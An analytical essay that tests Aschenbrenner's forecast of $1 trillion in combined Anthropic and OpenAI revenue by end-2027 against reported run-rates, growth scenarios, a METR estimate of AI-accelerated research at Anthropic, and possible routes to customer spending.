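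Aschenbrenner's arithmetic for reaching $100 billion by mid-2026 was generous. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or twenty months at six months per doubling, so a start in early 2025 leads to autumn 2026. Extrapolating at the same rate from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024 gives a little over $50 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion only in December 2026.

Anthropic, a company he had not named, came close to that last figure. Its run-rate was probably about $55 billion at the end of June 2026, judging by its $47 billion in late May and $65 billion two months later. Much of the miss therefore came from optimistic rounding, and the trend held up well.

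The trend Aschenbrenner extended was less accurate for OpenAI, whose revenue it was based on. Doubling every six months would have taken OpenAI's run-rate to $16 billion in August 2025 and $64 billion in August 2026, but the actual figures were about $13 billion and $40 billion. Anthropic's growth made up the difference, and the two labs' combined run-rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. It doubled about every five and a half months, slightly faster than the trend.

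How good the forecast looks therefore depends on what one counts:

- No single lab had a $100 billion run-rate in mid-2026, and Anthropic was still at $81 billion in October. To meet even the looser deadline of the end of 2026, it would have to grow by 11% a month in November and December.
- The two labs together were at around $90 billion at the end of June and passed $100 billion within a few weeks. Axios's August figures add up to $105 billion.
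- For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the companies he actually had in mind, the answer is harder to establish, because much of their AI revenue is mixed in with cloud computing, office software and advertising.

He also misjudged what customers would buy and from whom. To show that $100 billion was within reach, he pointed out that Microsoft Office had around 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in $140 billion a year. Instead, coding agents drove much of the growth, and the companies selling the models directly earned a large part of the revenue. He was still roughly right about how much customers would spend, so the letter's total could also be right even if its account of future customers is wrong.

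In the essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that "beyond $100B, it gets harder to see the contours," but he thought higher revenue would follow if AI was on the way to matching human abilities.

Aschenbrenner's successful 2024 extrapolation gives limited support to the new forecast, because it is only one case and it assumed that a growth rate OpenAI had recently achieved would continue. Reaching $1 trillion requires growth to speed up again. Doubling every six months from today's $149 billion would give about $750 billion at the end of 2027, and continuing the growth seen since August would give at most $500 billion.

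## How much the forecast depends on OpenAI

Implicator.ai calculated that Anthropic has grown 7.6% a month since the summer and OpenAI 21%. It averaged the two to get 13.7% for the pair, slightly less than the 14.6% the forecast requires. At these rates, Anthropic is growing about half as fast as it needs to, and OpenAI has to make up the difference. Nine days after the date on Aschenbrenner's letter, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

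### Anthropic's uneven three months

Anthropic's run-rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a factor of 1.246 over three months. The cube root of 1.246 is 1.076, so the run-rate grew by an average of 7.6% a month.

Few of those months were close to the average. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate was $10 billion higher at the end of October than on 30 September. So it grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September, and by 14% in October. Over fourteen months, the slower pace would take it to about $150 billion and the faster one to about $510 billion.

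A new model probably explains part of the jump. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September at 40% of the price of its top model, Claude Fable 5.1, and the new model nearly matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks. October was Opus 5.5's first full month on sale. If customers moved work to Anthropic because of that release, the run-rate could stay at its new level without still rising at 14% a month.

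Anthropic does not seem to have published a run-rate for November. The same Huxiu article, dated 5 December, still compares Anthropic's October figure with OpenAI's November one. Another month of 7.6% growth would have taken Anthropic's run-rate to about $87 billion, and another month of growth like October's would have taken it to about $92 billion.

### Where OpenAI's 21% comes from

OpenAI's monthly growth rate is calculated from a single figure. In October the company told prospective investors that its run-rate had grown by 77% during the third quarter, and its enterprise run-rate by 107%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The 77% growth works out to 21% a month, since the cube root of 1.77 is 1.21.

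*相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the 77% as growth over a year, which is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 160% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Growth of 77% over a year would be less than 5% a month, and would mean that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

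The reports of nearly 50% growth are also correct. They compare third-quarter revenue of $10 billion with second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. The 77% figure is the growth in run-rate from the end of June to the end of September. Dividing September's $50 billion run-rate by 1.77 gives about $28 billion for June. That is slightly more than the $26.8 billion a year implied by second-quarter revenue, as expected if the company was growing slowly then. Quarterly revenue rose by less than the run-rate because it includes the slow weeks at the start of the third quarter.

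Even so, the two figures are consistent only if most of the growth came late in the quarter. Steady growth of 21% a month from June's $28 billion would have produced about $10.5 billion of revenue in the quarter, 56% more than in the previous one. 鲍 cites a *Financial Times* report that the run-rate was only about $30 billion at the end of July. If so, OpenAI took in $2.5 billion in July and about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $3.3 billion for August, a run-rate of $40 billion. Its run-rate would then have grown by about 6% in July, 33% in August and 25% in September. This pattern also explains why OpenAI's September run-rate was 25% higher than its annualized third-quarter revenue, which steadier growth could not.

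Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* doesn't fit the other figures. It reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the run-rate had risen by more than 20% in July alone, which would put it at about $34 billion at the end of that month. Brockman's total of over $40 billion might be a gross figure, since $30 billion net is about $41 billion gross at September's gross-to-net ratio, but that would not explain the 20% rise.

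The July figure also affects estimates of how sharply the labs' growth slowed. The estimate of 8–9% a month since August starts from Epoch AI's total of $105 billion, which includes $40 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI's net run-rate was $30 billion at the end of July, the two labs' combined gross run-rate grew from about $106 billion to $149 billion in three months, or 12% a month. On that basis, it grew 14.6% a month in August and September, which is the pace the forecast requires. In October it grew only 7%, assuming OpenAI's run-rate had already stopped growing, although Anthropic had an excellent month.

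Businesses supplied most of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue doubled from the previous quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%, and that each now makes up half of the total (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). That means enterprise revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, which accounts for three-quarters of the total increase.

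Part of that demand came from new models. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and that GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's image models also helped sales to developers. OpenAI's revenue had grown by just 17% in the second quarter, or a little over 5% a month, so the 21% is the pace of one very good quarter.

### What the 13.7% average leaves out

Implicator.ai's 13.7% is an average weighted by size. Anthropic makes up 54% of the $149 billion and OpenAI 46%, so the calculation is

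0.54 × 7.6% + 0.46 × 21% ≈ 13.7%

This is the right growth rate for the first month. Compounding it for fourteen months gives about $900 billion, which suggests the labs would narrowly miss the target if they kept up their recent growth.

But the weights change because OpenAI is growing faster. At these rates, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in mid-December 2026 and make up about 81% of the total a year later, when the combined run-rate would be growing by more than 18% a month. Compounding each lab separately gives about $226 billion for Anthropic and $977 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2027. Their combined run-rate would pass $1 trillion in late November and reach $1.2 trillion by the end of the year.

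The correct calculation is more favorable to the forecast than Implicator.ai's average, but it depends far more on OpenAI, which supplies 86% of the increase. OpenAI would have to grow more than fourteenfold in fourteen months. If its consumer business grew by 20% a quarter from about $25 billion, it would reach only about $60 billion, leaving more than $900 billion for businesses to pay.

OpenAI's own reported target of $70 billion net for the end of 2026 implied growth of 40% in the fourth quarter, or 12% a month. If it had met that target and kept growing at that rate through 2027, it would have ended the year at about $270 billion net, or roughly $365 billion gross at September's ratio of gross to net revenue. With Anthropic's $226 billion, the total would have been around $590 billion, compared with the $1 trillion forecast.

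### OpenAI's flat October and November

If OpenAI's net run-rate had grown 21% a month, it would have reached $73 billion at the end of November. The *Journal*'s sources put it at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below what the company had expected.

"Flat" may be slightly too strong, because both figures are rounded. If the run-rate grew 4% a month, from $48 billion to $52 billion, reporters might still call it roughly unchanged. But the shortfall against the target of about $62.5 billion is too large to be due to rounding.

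The *Journal*'s sources mainly blame the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. On OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending in the week to 3 December, 虎嗅网 reports. GPT-6 Astra had 23.9% at the same point after its release. Developers on OpenRouter can easily switch models, so these shares probably vary much more than OpenAI's total sales.

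A poor launch can explain only part of the flat period, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, more than three-quarters of the way through the two months. The launch may be why growth did not resume in late November, but something else must have held revenue back in October.

Competition fits the dates better. GPT-6 Astra had done well in September partly because it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used set of tests at 40% of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 appeared 19 days later and took away much of that advantage. Google followed on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 had 33.4% of OpenRouter spending, a larger share than GPT-6 Astra ever had. Anthropic's run-rate rose by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's seems to have stalled, so some customers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. If they did, Anthropic's increase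 is weaker evidence about total demand for AI than it seems.

OpenAI also had no new top model to offer between early September and mid-November. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, and 虎嗅网 reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety research. OpenAI acknowledged on 30 November that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

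OpenAI's cheaper models may also have hurt its revenue. On 30 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost in OpenAI's tests, according to 孙. A customer who switched and gave the model no extra work would have paid OpenAI much less. None of the *Journal*'s sources is reported to have given this explanation, but it is consistent with their account of spending. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of the *Journal*'s story, reports that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped.

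OpenAI's public reply does not dispute the figure. A spokesman told the *Journal* that the company is "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, Landymore reports, and pointed to fast-growing advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. OpenAI also told Fortune that its enterprise run-rate doubled in the third quarter, which is true but covers the months before the stall. Advertising, even at the $3 billion a year extrapolated from Cyber Monday, is only about 6% of the company's run-rate. 박 adds that OpenAI plans new models for markets such as cybersecurity and had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. With that much cash, two flat months do not threaten the company's survival, but the cash does not count as revenue.

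The response inside the company seems to have been more urgent. 虎嗅网 cites reports that Brockman told employees in early December that user numbers would no longer be the most important measure before OpenAI goes public. "Time-discounted revenue" would replace them, which means prioritizing work that brings in money soon. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to the coding product formerly called Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk.

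Growth rates measured over a few months quickly go out of date. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 11 November 2026) described OpenAI's growth as accelerating and Anthropic's as slowing. By then, Anthropic had already had its month of 14% growth, and OpenAI was probably halfway through its flat period.

### The totals after the November news

If OpenAI's gross run-rate is still $68 billion and stays there, and Anthropic keeps growing by 7.6% a month, their combined run-rate will be about $294 billion at the end of 2027, less than a third of the forecast. Replacing one OpenAI growth rate with the next available one lowers the projected total by $900 billion.

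OpenAI's own plan is a better guide than either projection, neither of which is a sensible forecast for the company. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's latest projections show revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. They seem to allow for the bad autumn. They imply revenue of $35 billion this year, of which OpenAI earned about $22 billion in the first three quarters. That leaves about $13 billion for the fourth, roughly what a run-rate of $50 billion would bring in over a quarter.

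If OpenAI started 2027 at a run-rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow by about 11% a month to reach $105 billion in sales for the year. It has averaged 8–9% a month so far in 2026, from a run-rate of a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. At 11% a month, it would end 2027 at a run-rate of around $175 billion net, or $240 billion gross if the ratio between the two stays the same.

The table combines three paths for OpenAI with two for Anthropic. All amounts are gross run-rates at the end of 2027.

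| Anthropic's growth | OpenAI's growth | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% a month | 21% a month, as in the third quarter | $226 billion | $977 billion | $1,203 billion |
| 7.6% a month | None | $226 billion | $68 billion | $294 billion |
| 7.6% a month | As in OpenAI's own projections | $226 billion | $240 billion | $466 billion |
| 14% a month, as in October | None | $512 billion | $68 billion | $580 billion |
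| 14% a month, as in October | As in OpenAI's own projections | $512 billion | $240 billion | $752 billion |

Only the first row reaches $1 trillion, and it is based on growth that OpenAI has since failed to sustain. The last row assumes that Anthropic repeats its best recent month fourteen times and that OpenAI meets its plan, which still leaves the labs about $250 billion short.

The same calculation, run backwards, gives the growth each lab needs by the end of 2027. OpenAI has thirteen months after November to achieve it, and Anthropic has fourteen months after its last published figure.

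| OpenAI's monthly growth from December 2026 | OpenAI at end-2027 | Monthly growth Anthropic needs from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 19.1% |
| 5% | $128 billion | 18.5% |
| 10% | $235 billion | 17.4% |
| 15% | $418 billion | 15.1% |
| 20.6% | $774 billion | 7.6% |

OpenAI's growth rate makes little difference across most of this range. If OpenAI grows by 10% a month instead of not at all, the monthly growth Anthropic needs falls by less than two percentage points. If Anthropic grows slowly, the forecast could come true only if OpenAI grew by more than 20% a month for over a year, about as fast as in its exceptional third quarter. Even with no growth at OpenAI, the forecast would come true if Anthropic grew by 19% a month. That is very fast, but Anthropic averaged about 25% a month over the first ten months of 2026, from a much smaller base.

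All of these figures assume that OpenAI's gross run-rate was flat because its net run-rate was, but that may not be true. OpenAI put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's cloud marketplace on 9 November, and Friar told reporters that selling through other companies' clouds should drive growth in 2027, now that OpenAI is no longer bound by a restrictive contract with Microsoft. If more customers buy through partners who keep part of the money, gross revenue will grow faster than net. The effect is probably still small after three weeks, but by the end of 2027 it could make OpenAI's announced run-rate a poor guide to its contribution to the $1 trillion.

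### The split in Aschenbrenner's letter

Implicator.ai concluded that the forecast depends on OpenAI by extrapolating the labs' recent growth. But Aschenbrenner reportedly expects most of the revenue to come from Anthropic. His base case for Anthropic is $600 billion to $780 billion, which requires growth of 15% to 18% a month from October's $81 billion. OpenAI would then need only $220 billion to $400 billion to bring the total to $1 trillion, which requires growth of 9% to 15% a month from an unchanged $68 billion in November.

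If Anthropic reaches the top of its range, OpenAI could therefore supply its share of the $1 trillion by growing slightly faster than it has on average this year, and meeting its own projections would be enough. If Anthropic reaches only the bottom of the range, OpenAI would need about $160 billion more than those projections imply.

The November news is less damaging to this version of the forecast than to Implicator.ai's. The weak point is Anthropic, which must grow at least twice as fast as its recent average, and slightly faster than in October, for more than a year. Its growth has been slowing, averaging between 11% and 12% a month from late May to the end of October but 7.6% over the last three of those months. Neither lab's recent revenue figures suggest a sustained return to monthly growth of 15% or more, so Aschenbrenner's case depends on his reasons for expecting AI progress to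 speed up and revenue to follow.

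## From AI progress to revenue

Aschenbrenner expects the labs' revenue to keep rising with AI progress. He expects about three normal years of progress in 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. A normal year is the amount AI improved in a typical recent year, before AI sped up the research; 晓静 describes it as a year at the pace of 2024. The fund models a range of two to six normal years for 2027, with a median of three. According to Faisal, Aschenbrenner compares three normal years with the jump from GPT-4 to today's models.

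### Three years of progress in one

The letter tracks progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. A lab can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips, or by finding a training method that gets the same result from half as many. 凤凰网 reports that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three.

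These factors multiply, so their gains can be added as powers of ten. In a normal year, hardware and algorithms each add half a power of ten, for a total of one. If algorithms improve twice as fast as before, the total rises to 1.5, and if they improve three times as fast, it rises to two. This matches the letter's estimate that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as before and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

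Three normal years of AI progress in 2027 would mean a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If hardware improves at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve at five times their old speed, about twice as fast as Aschenbrenner thinks they are improving now. The low end of his range, two normal years of progress, requires only three times the old speed, which he thinks the labs may already have reached. The high end requires eleven times the old speed.

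He expects the extra speed to come from automation. The fund projects that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. Aschenbrenner concedes in the letter that the fund assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data, so the dates are not evidence for his expectation.

The November date hardly matters for revenue, though. The forecast is about sales in December, and a lab that automated its research in November would still have to train, test, release and sell a better model. December's revenue will depend mostly on the progress labs make by the summer. If AI keeps improving at 1.5 to 2 times the normal pace, the eight months to the end of June 2027 will bring between 1.0 and 1.3 normal years' worth of progress. The revenue forecast therefore depends much less on automated research than the superintelligence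 forecast does.

### The labs' figures on their own research

Some of the letter's evidence comes from the labs. 虎嗅网 reports that at the end of August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked 19 hours for every hour a human researcher worked, up from 0.2 hours in February. Anthropic's engineers each add more than 45 times as much code a day as they did in 2024. In OpenAI's research organization, agents put in about eight working days for every one a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

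These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's engineers reportedly add only 5.1 times as much code as before, yet OpenAI's best model was about level with Anthropic's in September. AI also tends to write longer code than people do, and some of that code is for small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this problem. According to 晓静, he acknowledges in the letter that researchers with AI may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments. Experiments need scarce chips, and some research depends on human judgment and on decisions that must be made in sequence. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration without stopping it. But to improve algorithms five times as fast as before, the labs would need to run far more than twice as many experiments,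 or choose them much better.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI models can do. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

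The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

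METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This supports the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument, but he based his own estimates on METR's, so they are not separate evidence. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and hardware progress hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving 2.8 times as fast, near the top of his range. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, they would be improving 1.8 times as fast, just below his range.

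Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. The tests also cover well-specified tasks with clear right and wrong answers, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of them. It is uncertain how well the scores reflect usefulness in ordinary work, which is what customers pay for.

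The evaluators' findings about the near future are mixed. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". A lot would have to change in the eight months before Claude is supposed to automate half of Anthropic's research. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

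### The naive revenue model

To turn progress into revenue, Aschenbrenner uses a curve that he calls a naive model. Published accounts of the letter give several of its results but not its equation. This reconstruction comes close to them:

revenue = base × k^p

Here the base is the current run-rate, p is the number of normal years of progress still to come, and k is the factor by which each of them multiplies revenue. A k of about 4 matches the letter's long-run trend, which 虎嗅网 reports as about fourfold growth in lab revenue a year. The letter's own equation may be more complicated.

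The formula takes Anthropic's $81 billion to $123 billion after 0.3 of a normal year of progress and to $186 billion after 0.6. This range nearly matches the $120–200 billion that investors reportedly expect. Aschenbrenner presumably used this calculation to conclude that investors expect only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year of progress in 2027, and that the market is "making the radical forecast".

This conclusion follows only if k stays at 4. Investors may instead expect a normal pace of progress but think that each normal year will now multiply Anthropic's revenue by 1.4 to 2.2, which would fit the same range of revenue.

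The letter's model gives a combined $6.3 trillion for the two labs after three normal years. Starting from $149 billion, that implies a k of about 3.5, since a k of 4 would give $9.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner may have fitted a slightly flatter curve for the pair, or started from an older and smaller total. He then lowers the result to about $2 trillion to allow for companies being slow to adopt AI, which is roughly what the formula gives after two normal years of progress.

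His forecast of more than $1 trillion is therefore well below what his own model produces. To reach $1 trillion, the labs would need 1.4 normal years of progress in the fourteen months to the end of 2027 if k is 4, or 1.5 if k is 3.5. Fourteen months at the normal pace is almost 1.2 years of progress, so AI would have to improve about 20% to 30% faster than normal, much less than the near-doubling measured at Anthropic.

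The table shows the combined run-rate at the end of 2027, starting from $149 billion, for different amounts of progress and values of k.

| Normal years of progress in 14 months | k = 2.5 | k = 3.5 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17, the normal pace | $430 billion | $640 billion | $750 billion |
| 1.4 | $540 billion | $860 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2.2, or 1.9 times the normal pace | $1.1 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
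| 3 | $2.3 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $9.5 trillion |

If progress merely continues at 1.9 times the normal pace, every column passes $1 trillion. Someone can therefore accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still doubt the forecast, but their doubt has to be about k.

### Better models or more time

Estimating k is hard because, until late 2025, each calendar year brought roughly one normal year of progress. Revenue may have quadrupled in a year because the models improved, or because customers had another year to hear about them, try them and build them into their work. A curve fitted to those years cannot separate the two effects.

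A slightly longer formula shows how much this matters:

revenue = base × a^t × q^p

Now t is the number of calendar years, a is the yearly growth from adoption, and q is the growth from each normal year of AI progress. Past revenue growth determines only the product of a and q, which is about 4. If all the growth came from progress, fitting three normal years of progress in by the end of 2027 would take the labs to a run-rate of $9.5 trillion. If it all came from adoption, they would reach $750 billion however fast AI improved. If a and q were both 2, the same three years of progress would take them to about $2.7 trillion.

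If adoption keeps adding to revenue as fast as before, three normal years of AI progress will bring the labs to Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion, even if progress explains only slightly more than a tenth of their past growth. If adoption stopped adding to revenue and each normal year of progress doubled it, three normal years would bring revenue to $1.2 trillion, but two would bring it to only $600 billion.

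### A test on 2026

The past year provides a test of the model because AI progress sped up. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the first ten months of 2026 brought about 1.6 normal years' worth of progress. With a k of 4, the labs' combined run-rate should have grown ninefold, from $30 billion to about $270 billion. It reached $131 billion, measured on the same mixed basis of gross and net revenue.

The model does much better with the lower estimate of 1.4 times the normal pace, which gives about $150 billion. So either progress sped up less than Anthropic's test scores suggest, or revenue responds to it less strongly than the model assumes, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

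Anthropic's run-rate grew ninefold in those ten months, from $9 billion to $81 billion, as the formula predicts with a k of 4. But it also grew ninefold in 2025, when AI progress ran at the normal pace for most of the year. Its annual growth rate therefore rose from ninefold to the equivalent of fourteenfold, while a model fitted to its 2025 growth would have predicted a much larger rise. Some of the growth in both years also came from overtaking OpenAI, which a model of AI progress is not meant to explain.

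The most recent months fit worst. With a k of 4, revenue should grow by about 25% a month at 1.9 times the normal pace, and by 18% at 1.4 times. The pair's revenue has grown by only 8–12% a month since August.

These growth rates imply that k has been between 1.6 and 2.6 in recent months, depending on the estimates of revenue and progress. If AI makes three normal years of progress, k must be at least 1.9 for the labs to reach $1 trillion. At 1.6 they would reach only about $610 billion, so Aschenbrenner could be right about AI progress in 2027 and still be badly wrong about revenue.

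Three months is a short test, and revenue might trail progress. Lorica notes that the evaluators at Anthropic looked at data on unreleased models, which customers cannot pay for yet. A shortage of computing capacity may also have held back sales. But OpenAI's revenue stayed flat even after a new model came out, so releasing a model doesn't guarantee that revenue will catch up.

### The dispute over progress and adoption

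In their article for Epoch AI, You and Bye write that if AI progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as existing AI spread to more users. This contradicts the naive model, in which revenue stops growing if AI stops improving.

Aschenbrenner could reply that this makes investors look even more cautious, because spreading use should add to whatever growth they expect from better models. That is a fair point about the bottom of the investors' range, but the same correction weakens his case for very high revenue. A model that attributes growth from adoption to AI progress will predict too little revenue when progress is slow and too much when it is fast. He forecasts three normal years of progress in one, a pace well outside the range in which anyone has observed how revenue responds.

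You and Bye also describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes AI better. Some of the past correlation between progress and revenue therefore exists because revenue drove progress. If sales stay weak, the labs may have less to spend on the hardware component of effective compute, although investors' money can cover the gap for a time.

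Epoch AI points to a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research, rather than to test scores. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It suits Aschenbrenner's argument because customers pay for work that AI can take over, and they have paid most readily for coding.

A lab can automate its own research without selling anything more. 晓静 reports that about 15% of Anthropic's computing power went to its own use of Claude in September, and a lab cannot sell that capacity to customers at the same time. If revenue is nevertheless a good sign of how much work AI can automate, the autumn slowdown counts against Aschenbrenner, because it is a reason to expect less automation.

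In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the broader objection that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But a bank that buys a better model still has to decide who checks the model's work, who answers for its mistakes and which old procedures to drop.

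They have some historical support. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on research by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs comparing AI with personal computers, which took 15 years to show up clearly in productivity figures. This is weaker evidence about lab revenue than it looks, because companies paid for computers long before economists could measure the benefit. The forecast requires customers to pay for AI by December 2027, even if they haven't become more productive by then.

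The best reply to Kapoor and his co-authors is that companies quickly began paying for coding agents after late 2025, which could not have happened if organizations always needed years to change. But software companies may be a special case, because programmers can run code to see whether it works, and there is no similarly quick way to check a legal opinion or a business plan. Kapoor and his co-authors see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones, and the estimate of Anthropic's progress covers only tasks that can be checked.

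Aschenbrenner argues that other office work follows coding after a delay. 虎嗅网 reports that, according to the letter, AI's advances in mathematics come six to nine months before those in coding, which come 12 to 18 months before those in other white-collar work. If the delay is counted from late 2025, the next surge should begin between late 2026 and mid-2027. That would leave about six months to a year for spending to build up by the end of 2027. Six months is less time than coding agents took to bring in $75 billion.

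## Who would pay a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner describes two ways the labs could reach $1 trillion in revenue. In the first, AI spreads from programmers to office workers in general, and the labs earn an amount equal to a small percentage of those workers' pay. In the second, a small number of people each run teams of AI agents, at a cost of millions of dollars a year per person. Both could happen at once, so neither has to account for the full amount.

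### A share of white-collar pay

According to the letter, white-collar workers worldwide earn about $30 trillion a year. 虎嗅网 reports that AI revenue would be $600 billion at 2% of that total, and $3 trillion at a share like the one AI has already reached in coding. The forecast $1 trillion would be 3.3% of those earnings, and today's $149 billion is 0.5%.

Many employers spend about 3.3% of pay on one annual pay rise, so a cost of that size is not outlandish. But total pay is a poor guide to what AI companies can collect. Lorica (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic's IPO* about a similar number in Anthropic's filing, which estimates that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year. A company that saves $1 million in salaries by using AI will not pay the whole $1 million to a lab, especially if another lab offers to do the work for less.

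Coding is the only part of the wage-based argument that uses actual sales. It brings in about $90 billion a year, which the letter equates to about 15% of US pay in software, IT and data science. That implies total pay of $600 billion, enough for five million people at $120,000 each, which is roughly the size of the American technology workforce. The $90 billion is more than Anthropic's whole run-rate, so it must include other labs' sales. It is about 60% of the two labs' combined total.

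The comparison sets worldwide revenue against US pay, because the labs sell coding tools everywhere. If a third of the coding revenue comes from customers abroad, the US share is 10%. Aschenbrenner may have made a correction like this, since 15% of $30 trillion would be $4.5 trillion and his $3 trillion is exactly 10%. 虎嗅网 gives both numbers without explaining the gap. The comparison could also use worldwide pay. If programmers in other countries together earn as much as those in the US, AI's share is 7.5%, and the same share of all white-collar pay would be about $2.3 trillion.

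The mixed figures exaggerate the potential market, but even the lowest of these results is more than twice the forecast. To reach $1 trillion, the labs would need less than half the share they have reached in coding.

They are nowhere near that in other office work. Consumers supply about $25 billion of OpenAI's run-rate. Subtracting that and the $90 billion from coding leaves roughly $34 billion of the $149 billion from all other business use, or about 0.1% of white-collar pay. If coding revenue tripled by the end of 2027 and OpenAI's consumer revenue doubled, revenue from other business use would still have to grow twentyfold, to $680 billion, for the total to reach $1 trillion.

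Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for companies, for work other than coding, according to Anthropic's IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That is less than $900 a year, so $1 trillion in annual revenue would require more than 1.1 billion such users. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to a profile of Anthropic by the research firm Sacra (2026). If all of them used it at the average rate, Deloitte would pay less than $425 million a year.

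The average could rise a lot if office workers stopped asking Claude questions and started handing it whole assignments, as programmers have. In one early case mentioned by Sacra, PwC, another consulting firm, reports cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, says the labs have not yet built anything besides coding agents that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive. The wage route also extrapolates from one corner of the technology industry to the whole economy. In the same article, the economist Benjamin Moll suggests that AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate this way from their own corner.

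The labs can also lose existing customers when they sell to other professions. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. In this case the revenue stayed within OpenAI and Anthropic, but not every customer that leaves one will move to the other.

### 50,000 people at $20 million each

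The heavy-user route reaches $1 trillion a year if 50,000 Claude users each spend about $20 million. 凤凰网 describes these users as companies, but they are people. The caption 晓静 gives for the letter's chart refers to 50,000 people, and 虎嗅网 equates them to 0.03% of the US workforce, which is correct for that number of people.

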